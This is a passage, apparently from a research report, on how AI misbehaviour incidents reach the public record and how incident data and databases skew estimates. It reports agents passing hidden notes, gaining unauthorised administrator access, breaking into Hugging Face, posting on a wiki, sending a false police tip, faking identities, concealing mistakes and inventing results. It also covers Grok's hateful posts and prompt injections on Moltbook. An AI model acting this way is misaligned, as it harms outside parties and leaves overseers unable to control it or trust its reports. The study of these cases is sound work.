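OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September in a post on X. It said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face break-in had instead gone through the company's process for security incidents because it affected the security of both companies. OpenAI saw the wiki posts as another example of misalignment it had already described in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes on GPT-5.6. It promised a framework for reporting such cases and published the resulting procedure later that month.

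Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in and so would not have belonged in a report on the break-in.

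Willison doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, because the evidence was on public websites. That is a reasonable argument against a deliberate plan, though people sometimes hope nobody will look. Even without such a plan, OpenAI's own explanation is enough to account for a large gap in the public record. If a company classifies an incident as research, the public may learn that its models sometimes behave in a certain way without learning what they did or to whom. A general description in a system card would not have told DseWiki's moderator where the posts were coming from.

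### More sites and some fake posts

Within hours of the report, independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites to any company.

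Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that other searchers found different kinds of traces. Kenneth DeGraff discovered that agents had used other people's exposed access keys to fetch public crime statistics from an FBI site. Some of these requests, and one of the keys, were in a publicly readable log on a Vanderbilt University page. The new finds also included activity from before and after the period covered by the first report.

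Six groups eventually reported further sites, but their totals differ. CivAI, a nonprofit, counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. A total depends partly on how much evidence a group requires before listing a site. Fake agent posts also appeared after the report came out, so a post made after 4 September is much weaker evidence than one that a site's own records date to June.

The posts had been on public pages for months, and searchers found more of them within hours once they knew what to look for. The chance of this behaviour coming to public attention had been low mainly because hardly anyone was looking. It is probably still low for agents that behaved differently, since searching for known names and phrases mostly finds similar posts.

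### The break-in at Hugging Face

The public first heard about the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion but that the company did not know which model the agents used. It suggested that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used an unrestricted one. For five days, the break-in appeared in the public record to be a case of people misusing AI, so anyone counting cases of misalignment would have left it out.

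The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the company's side of the story:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software store |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
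| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the store, and OpenAI discovers that they had gained administrator access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
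| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. People at the company had seen the agents' messages in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the messages' significance.

OpenAI was also lucky to get the alert on 19 July. The agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was unrelated to how they got into Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

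In late July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the public learned about the events of May only in early August, when OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference.

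OpenAI also let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee examine the agents' behaviour. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. It also excluded most of the wiki activity, which the public still did not know about when the report came out on 26 August. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An outside investigation can be accurate about what it covers and still leave the public unaware of a related incident.

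### Failed attacks and missed transcripts

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found traces of AI agents in the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of the findings, agents with ordinary data-gathering tasks tried three times between 25 May and 21 June to exploit weaknesses in websites that had not given them the data they were looking for. The targets were a university library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health agency, and all three attempts failed. Transluce linked two of the attempts to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing.

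Transluce also found the same pattern of behaviour as early as 6 March, two months before the first event in OpenAI's technical report. Transluce did not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the earliest activity. Failed attacks like these are especially likely to be missing from the public record, because a website owner who loses nothing has little reason to investigate.

Anthropic's three break-ins described in the first section went unnoticed for up to four months. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, according to The State of AI, and published its findings on 30 July.

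The first search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in September. It therefore found three of the four known incidents, and a smaller share of the total if there are others that neither search found. The Next Web reports that all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence about how often such break-ins happen in other tests.

Anthropic also changed its mind about why the incidents happened. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards an answer that let the models carry on. The July report identified the right models and was mostly right about what they did, but its explanation was more reassuring than the one Anthropic settled on.

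In October 2026 Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

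The false tip was marked as spam, as the wiki posts had been. In both cases, outsiders received a misbehaving model's output but had no good way to tell what it was. An incident can therefore affect people outside the company but stay out of the public record until the developer or a researcher identifies it.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The last column of this table is a judgement about what would have happened if the agents had affected nobody outside the company.

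| Incident | Who noticed first | Who knew before the public | Delay before publication | Would it have come out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki posts | The moderator, who took them for spam | OpenAI staff, probably from 21 June | 103 days from the first post on DseWiki | Perhaps as a general finding in a system card |
| Messages between agents at OpenAI | An OpenAI team in late May | OpenAI staff | About 12 weeks from the first note | Not soon, since OpenAI described them only after the break-in |
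| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI from 20 July | 5 days to the victim's report, 10 to OpenAI's | Probably not as quickly or in as much detail |
| Attempts on data providers | Transluce, as far as anyone has said | Unknown | More than three months from the earliest activity | Unlikely, since the evidence came from a public service |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, from 23 July | Up to four months | Unlikely, since Anthropic was looking for contact with outside systems |
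| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic, in a later search | Anthropic | 41 days after its first report | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | About two months | Unlikely |

The messages between agents at OpenAI are the most useful comparison. Agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in May, but OpenAI kept this private until similar behaviour led to a break-in at another company. Damage to a third party seems to make an incident much more likely to become public. If so, the public record overstates the share of misbehaviour that harms outsiders and greatly understates the total amount of misbehaviour. This may be changing, because some of the cases OpenAI published in September had stayed on its own systems.

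### Eighteen incidents without a rate

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. For each, they recorded what the agent did, who reported it and how certain the attribution was. They included an incident only if they could read a first-hand source, such as a developer's disclosure or a victim's account. Their table has no separate row for the wiki posts.

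The paper gives further reasons, beyond selective disclosure, why its collection can't show how often agents misbehave. The collection contains only cases in which something went wrong, so it has no examples of agents that met the same obstacle and stopped. Several incidents came from the same company and the same test, so they are not independent. And except in one case, nobody has published how many runs the incidents came from.

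The exception is a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026 it deliberately gave agents internet access for cybersecurity tasks, and in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, the agents took actions it had not authorised. One agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two across its 35 runs. The developers' cybersecurity safeguards were switched off, so 8% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

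Almost all of the 18 incidents happened in training, testing or research. The only one involving an agent in public use was a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected the agent's contribution to a software project, and it is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Developers keep transcripts of their tests and can search them for misbehaviour, but outsiders can't search customers' private sessions, so finding only one case in public use doesn't show that agents rarely misbehave for customers.

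Even developers with full access can be slow to notice problems. OpenAI's monitor, which covered 20% of the training samples, took six weeks to detect GPT-5.6 Sol's plans to conceal mistakes.

### What the law made developers report

No law in force in the summer of 2026 clearly required a developer to tell the public about these incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition of such incidents concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

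The wiki posts about hiding from people might meet the first part of that definition, but a developer could easily argue that they don't meet the last part, because the agents were trying to do well on web-search exercises. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

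New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but takes effect only in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
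|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
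| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No automatic publication |
| Did it cover the 2026 incidents? | Probably not | No, not yet in force | Possibly |

OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived, according to Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI told European officials about the incident before Reuters made it public. US Representative Pat Ryan said that, after the Hugging Face break-in, he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

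Anthropic did not notice its first three incidents for months, so stricter reporting deadlines would have made no difference during that time. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to get access to models and run its own evaluations instead of relying on companies to report themselves. That could uncover some incidents that developers miss, but a regulator would need access to hundreds of millions of transcripts to repeat a search as wide as Anthropic's second one.

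## Which outputs users, journalists and databases pass on

The public learns what models do in ordinary use mostly from users who post something they saw. Other people share some of those posts, journalists write about a few, and incident databases copy from the news coverage. This process, viral sampling, hides dull or slow failures and makes strange or menacing ones look common.

### From a chat window to a database

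Users can only share failures they notice, and they are more likely to notice an agent wiping a disk than one invented figure in a long report. A lawyer or nurse who notices a failure may be unable to post the evidence because it includes a client's or patient's details. Strangers also have to understand the post quickly, so a failure that fits in one screenshot is much more likely to spread than one that takes forty pages of transcript to follow.

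| Step | What raises the chance of passing | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices | Strange wording, sudden damage | An error that looks like a good answer, harm that builds up slowly |
| The user posts | Humour, menace, a clear screenshot | Confidential work, embarrassment |
| Others share | Novelty, anger, a well-known account | A language few of them read, a long explanation |
| A journalist reports | A famous brand, a victim willing to talk | Technical detail, a failure that has become routine |
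| A database records | News articles in English about a single event | No news coverage, harm spread thinly over many people |

A widely shared screenshot is very weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a week, an output that occurs once in 100 million conversations turns up about ten times a week, and a single user can make it widely known by posting a screenshot.

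Research on ordinary news gives some idea of how people choose what to pass on. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. The false stories also differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. This novelty may not have caused the extra sharing, since false stories differ from true ones in other ways.

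Claire Robertson and colleagues had better evidence of cause in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), because the website Upworthy had randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. That effect alone is too small to make a rare behaviour look common. Neither team studied AI outputs, for which a clear screenshot and a famous brand may matter more than tone.

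### Sydney and Grok

In February 2023 Microsoft let early testers use a Bing chatbot code-named Sydney. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self". The chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript, so readers could see what had led to those replies. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and then limited each chat to five turns. It also said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so most users had never come near the conditions of the most famous conversation. Some users got hostile replies in shorter chats, but nobody published how often either kind of exchange happened.

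Publicity led users to prompt more offensive replies from Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". An apparent troll account then posted something inflammatory, and users asked Grok about it. According to Gizmodo, others joined in to prompt more replies once the first ones began to spread. One far-right user asked for more examples of Jews behaving badly, and Grok supplied names.

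In 2016, users also baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than a day after its release (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). But baiting explains only part of what Grok did. xAI tested Grok's instructions and blamed three lines, quoted in Willison (2025), which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made Grok echo hatred that was already in a thread. Users could easily provoke it into hateful replies, and a user who only asked a question in a hateful thread might get one too.

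The posts were genuine, since Grok published them from its own account. xAI removed some of them, but Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) notes that users had kept screenshots. The surviving evidence is therefore skewed towards the posts people found most shocking. xAI's apology, reported in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), states that the faulty update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the episode is better evidence of how little xAI checked an update before releasing it than of how the same model behaved in other products, for which it is poor evidence.

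Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council came closest to a count. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports his observation that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time", which neo-Nazis use to harass Jews, hundreds of times. He added that this was not new, so some of those posts may predate the faulty update. His count doesn't give a rate, because it doesn't include the number of replies Grok wrote in the same period.

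*Asking Grok* (2026) collected a random sample of 452,045 Grok replies by querying X minute by minute. The sample covers 7 March to 28 May 2025, so it ends about six weeks before Grok's antisemitic replies of 8 July. Anyone who had used the same method that day, before the deletions, could have estimated what share of Grok's replies were antisemitic.

Samples taken later can be biased in opposite directions. *@GrokSet* (2026), which introduces another collection of Grok conversations, warns that X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers could collect them, and treats its rate of toxic replies as a lower bound. But it also says that its sampling may favour busy or controversial threads. If toxic replies are more common in those threads, the measured rate could be higher than the true rate across all of Grok's replies, even with the worst ones missing.

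### Who wrote the Moltbook posts

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that prompts an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that had founded a religion, asked for private channels or called for the end of humanity. Reason (2026) quotes a New York Post headline, "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall".

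Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication. Two led to people who were marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that apparently never existed. Many other posts may just reflect what owners told their agents to write (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). The Daily Dot described screenshots one user published to show how they had directed their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

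People could also post without any AI, because Moltbook did not check who was writing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and a news investigation that found a flaw allowing anyone to post as any agent. By 29 March, Moltbook had more than 2.3 million posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) states that its researchers could not tell whether any given agent was acting on its own, was following a person's directions or was a person.

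Li tried to separate them by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person gives orders at odd hours. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

If an account posts every four hours on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of one hour, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.25. Li treated accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group, and the rest were in between.

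Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six famous themes and concluded that people had driven most of the themes. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. The table leaves out cryptocurrency promotion, which also started with an irregular account. The shutdown followed a security breach and lasted 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents.

| Theme | Share of content before the shutdown | Share afterwards | Timing of the first account |
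|---|---|---|---|
| "My human", agents' talk about their owners | 17.2% | 4.4% | Unclear, but Moltbook's own instructions suggested the phrase |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | Irregular |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | Unclear |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | 0.51% | 0.18% | Irregular |
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% | In between |

The absence of autonomous accounts among the first accounts is weak evidence, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six. If 15.3% of accounts were autonomous and each theme started with a random account, there would be about an even chance that none of the four was autonomous.

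The shutdown doesn't settle the matter either. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and takes this as confirmation that people were running them. But this conflicts with the paper's explanation for a high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February, which is that autonomous agents returned before the human operators did. Stewart's tracing of individual screenshots is more convincing, although it covers only three posts.

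How often hostile posts appeared is more useful to know than who wrote them. At the height of the alarm, about one post in 230 was hostile to humans, and after the shutdown it was about one in 1,700. These figures are based on keywords, so they include posts that people wrote or told agents to write. Agents probably became hostile unprompted even less often. But voting on Moltbook concentrated attention on a small share of posts even before users shared screenshots elsewhere. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

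Kahn cites an analysis that found hidden prompt injections in 2.6% of posts on Moltbook. These are instructions that an agent may obey when it reads them, for example by giving away its owner's data. They were about six times as common as hostility to humans was at its peak. People who relied on the viral posts that made Moltbook famous would have overestimated how rebellious the agents were and probably underestimated the risk of connecting one to their email.

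Famous cases may also influence later models. In 2017 Facebook researchers adjusted an experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate in English, and newspapers wrongly reported that the company had shut the bots down for inventing their own language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the experiment, told Kahn that this coverage was no doubt in the Moltbook agents' training data, and that their talk of secret languages was "an echo of an echo of an echo". That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether removing such stories from the training data would have changed what the agents wrote.

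### 698 incidents from X

A systematic search can find more cases than the few that go viral, but it still depends on what users choose to post. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs ran such a search for *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They wanted real examples of scheming because most earlier evidence came from artificial scenarios.

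The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts made on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap AI model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. In the paper's abstract, the researchers call these transcripts, but they had told the model to keep borderline cases, so many may contain no usable transcript.

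Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. Under its instructions, posts with no transcript scored 0, and those in which a mundane error was at least as likely as scheming scored 3. A post scored 5 if it clearly showed something that looked misaligned or covert and a mundane explanation was less plausible, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

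An incident could qualify for the study by showing either misalignment or covertness, but scheming requires both, so calling these "698 cases of scheming" would exaggerate the findings. Almost three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, 152 scored 6, and 29 scored 7. One, the agent's blog post attacking a software volunteer, scored 8.

The examples are often vivid. One agent kept deleting a user's emails after several orders to stop. Google's coding tool Antigravity emptied a user's entire drive, including years of photographs, when told to clear a cache. An agent running on the Chinese model Kimi was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. But most of the harm in the collection was minor or easy to undo. The researchers acknowledge that several of the worst cases may have happened because the agent misunderstood its instructions.

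In many of these examples, the model "admits" what it did, and sometimes why, when the user confronts it. One coding agent that had invented results gave its reason as "so you'd stop being angry". Such a confession makes a good screenshot, so users are more likely to post it. But models often go along with an accusation, so the stated motive may also be invented. Posts like these probably make failures look more deliberate than they were.

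The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, and Opus agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate that would matter here. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 to one in 500 of the posts that didn't deserve it, that would produce about 365 of the 895. Some true incidents will also have scored too low, since Opus had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

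The finding that received most attention was the growth in monthly incidents. The table compares the first month of the study with the last.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

If people had simply posted more about AI scheming, with the same mix of jokes, complaints and solid evidence, incidents should have grown about 1.7-fold. They grew almost three times as much. A general rise in posting therefore can't explain all of the growth, but changes in attention or use still could.

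Most of the incidents require an agent that can act on a computer, and several popular agents, including OpenClaw, came out during those five months. If such agents were the subject of 10% of the filtered posts in October and 30% in March, incidents per post would triple even if each agent misbehaved as often as before. In the formula N × r × s, that is a rise in N.

Users may also have become more likely to post good evidence. A user who has seen other people's screenshots of misbehaving agents knows what to capture, and a post with a full exchange can score 5 where a vague complaint would have scored 2. The blog post about the volunteer spread in mid-February, during the final month, and may have prompted others to come forward. The increase was far too large to be random variation in independent events, but a statistical test can't show which of these changes caused it. Shaffer Shane and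 colleagues concede that wider use or different reporting habits could explain the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track how inclined models are to scheme.

The collection also shows how unequally people share incidents, even though the search did not depend on popularity. The deleted emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, while the next most reported incident, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory, accounted for 11. Counting posts instead of incidents would give the emails about ten times as much weight as the home directory.

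The study's total of 698 is still likely to be far below the number of such incidents worldwide. The study covers only X, where technology workers are heavily represented, and many professionals can't share transcripts from work. It also found no clear case of a model giving a false account of its own reasoning, which the researchers attribute partly to how hard that is to notice outside an experiment. The total is a useful count of what people on X noticed and could show, but it isn't an upper limit. It also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions the posts came from.

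### Six filters before a database

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news articles, contained only a small fraction of the incidents they studied. Mengesha and colleagues explain such gaps by describing six stages between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and must recognise it as a failure of AI. A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

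Small advantages compound over six stages. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage and another has a 60% chance, the database will include 53% of the first kind but only 5% of the second. In one example from Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking reply from an American chatbot goes viral, the company makes a statement, and the case is almost certain to enter the database. In another, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises everyone in certain postcodes for years. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and eventually a new system replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern.

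Databases can also overcount incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically groups news articles four days at a time, so it may record a story that returns to the news after a week as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. At the time of the study it listed 9,218 incidents, against 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, where human editors group reports by event. For example, they filed 34 reports about Grok's antisemitic posts as one incident. But the AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of them, so its contents partly reflect what a small group of people read.

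The effect on slow harms is visible in a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that sexualised depiction was the most common type of harm to individual children, with 316 cases, while addiction or compulsive use had 79 and desensitisation, a gradual loss of sensitivity to disturbing material, had none. Fake nude images of a classmate cause an immediate scandal, and parents can call the police, but a child may slowly become dependent on a chatbot without any event that someone could report. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against using their ranking to judge which harm is greater. Many of their cases also involve people misusing AI, so the collection provides little evidence about misalignment.

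### Counting harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating how much harm occurred and how many opportunities for it existed, then comparing how much each grew. They tried this on conversations in which people in the United States turned to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to estimate, for 2024 and for 2025, the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

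An AI model searched the AI Incident Database for matching reports and estimated how many harms each report described. It found two matches for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. A graph of those totals would appear to show an enormous increase in harm.

Almost the whole increase came from two of the 12 matching reports for 2025. One assessed chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm, and the other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Both were composite reports, which cover many cases at once. Of the other ten, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and one was a composite report, a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the companion service Character.AI. Together, these ten probably added no more than a few dozen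 harms.

OpenAI's statement was also largely about exposure, meaning how often users raise the subject of suicide. OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Most of those conversations may not have involved a bad reply, so the database count treated exposure as harm. The count rose because OpenAI published the figure, and a company that kept the same figure private would have looked safer.

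The OECD's monitor showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale until the researchers manually removed composite reports and duplicates. For their own estimates, they combined OpenAI's figures with data on how many Americans use chatbots.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms counted from those reports | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
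| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual harms in those entries after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

On these estimates, more people received a bad response in 2025 than in 2024, even though the share of conversations with one fell from 60% to about 33%. A regulator deciding how many people need help should use the 4 million figure, but the falling share is the one to use when judging whether newer models are safer.

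The estimates in the last two rows are rough. The shares are probably too high because OpenAI graded its models on especially challenging conversations, and the researchers applied the results to all conversations on the subject. They also assumed that every other chatbot performed like ChatGPT, although many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are heavy users of companion services. The trend could still be right if these errors were equally large in both years. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining 32%, the data were too unclear to say.

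The better estimate and the misleading count both depend on OpenAI's October 2025 publication, which inflated the database total but also provided the figures for how often users raised the subject and how well the models replied. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, so the researchers could not check whether its record was better or worse.

### When failures stop being news

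A fall in reports per user can mean that models have improved or that people have lost interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use between 2023 and 2025. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. This index roughly doubled each year, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the whole period.

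Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, though they call the evidence directional and not definitive. The chance that a failure makes the news has probably changed over the same years. More journalists cover AI than in 2023, which increases the number of reports. But a chatbot inventing a court case is no longer very newsworthy, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this declining interest outweighs the extra attention. If the chance of a report had fallen by four fifths, the ratio would have fallen by the same amount without any improvement in the models.

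The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources. It rose sharply in the version without both the database and the lawsuits, partly because the remaining company data hardly cover 2023. The decline therefore depends mostly on those two sources, which record a failure only if somebody outside the company notices it and acts on it.

Trout and colleagues could make only one comparison within a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. This rate is a poor measure of misalignment because the actions mostly concern what users did, and better detection would raise their number. But it doesn't depend on whether a journalist finds a failure interesting, and it improved much less than the combined index.

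## Measuring behaviour in ordinary use

A random sample of conversations gives an unbiased estimate of how often a model misbehaves and can include failures that no user noticed or posted about. But developers hold almost all the conversations, and a person or program still has to recognise each failure in the sample.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has a method called deployment simulation for estimating how often a model will misbehave before it is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

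1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader checks every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
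5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tools.

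The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from OpenAI staff and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It includes no traffic from the coding tool Codex or from the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. People may keep their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, and agents do much of their work through Codex and the API. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary chat and are weak evidence about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

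### How accurate the forecasts were

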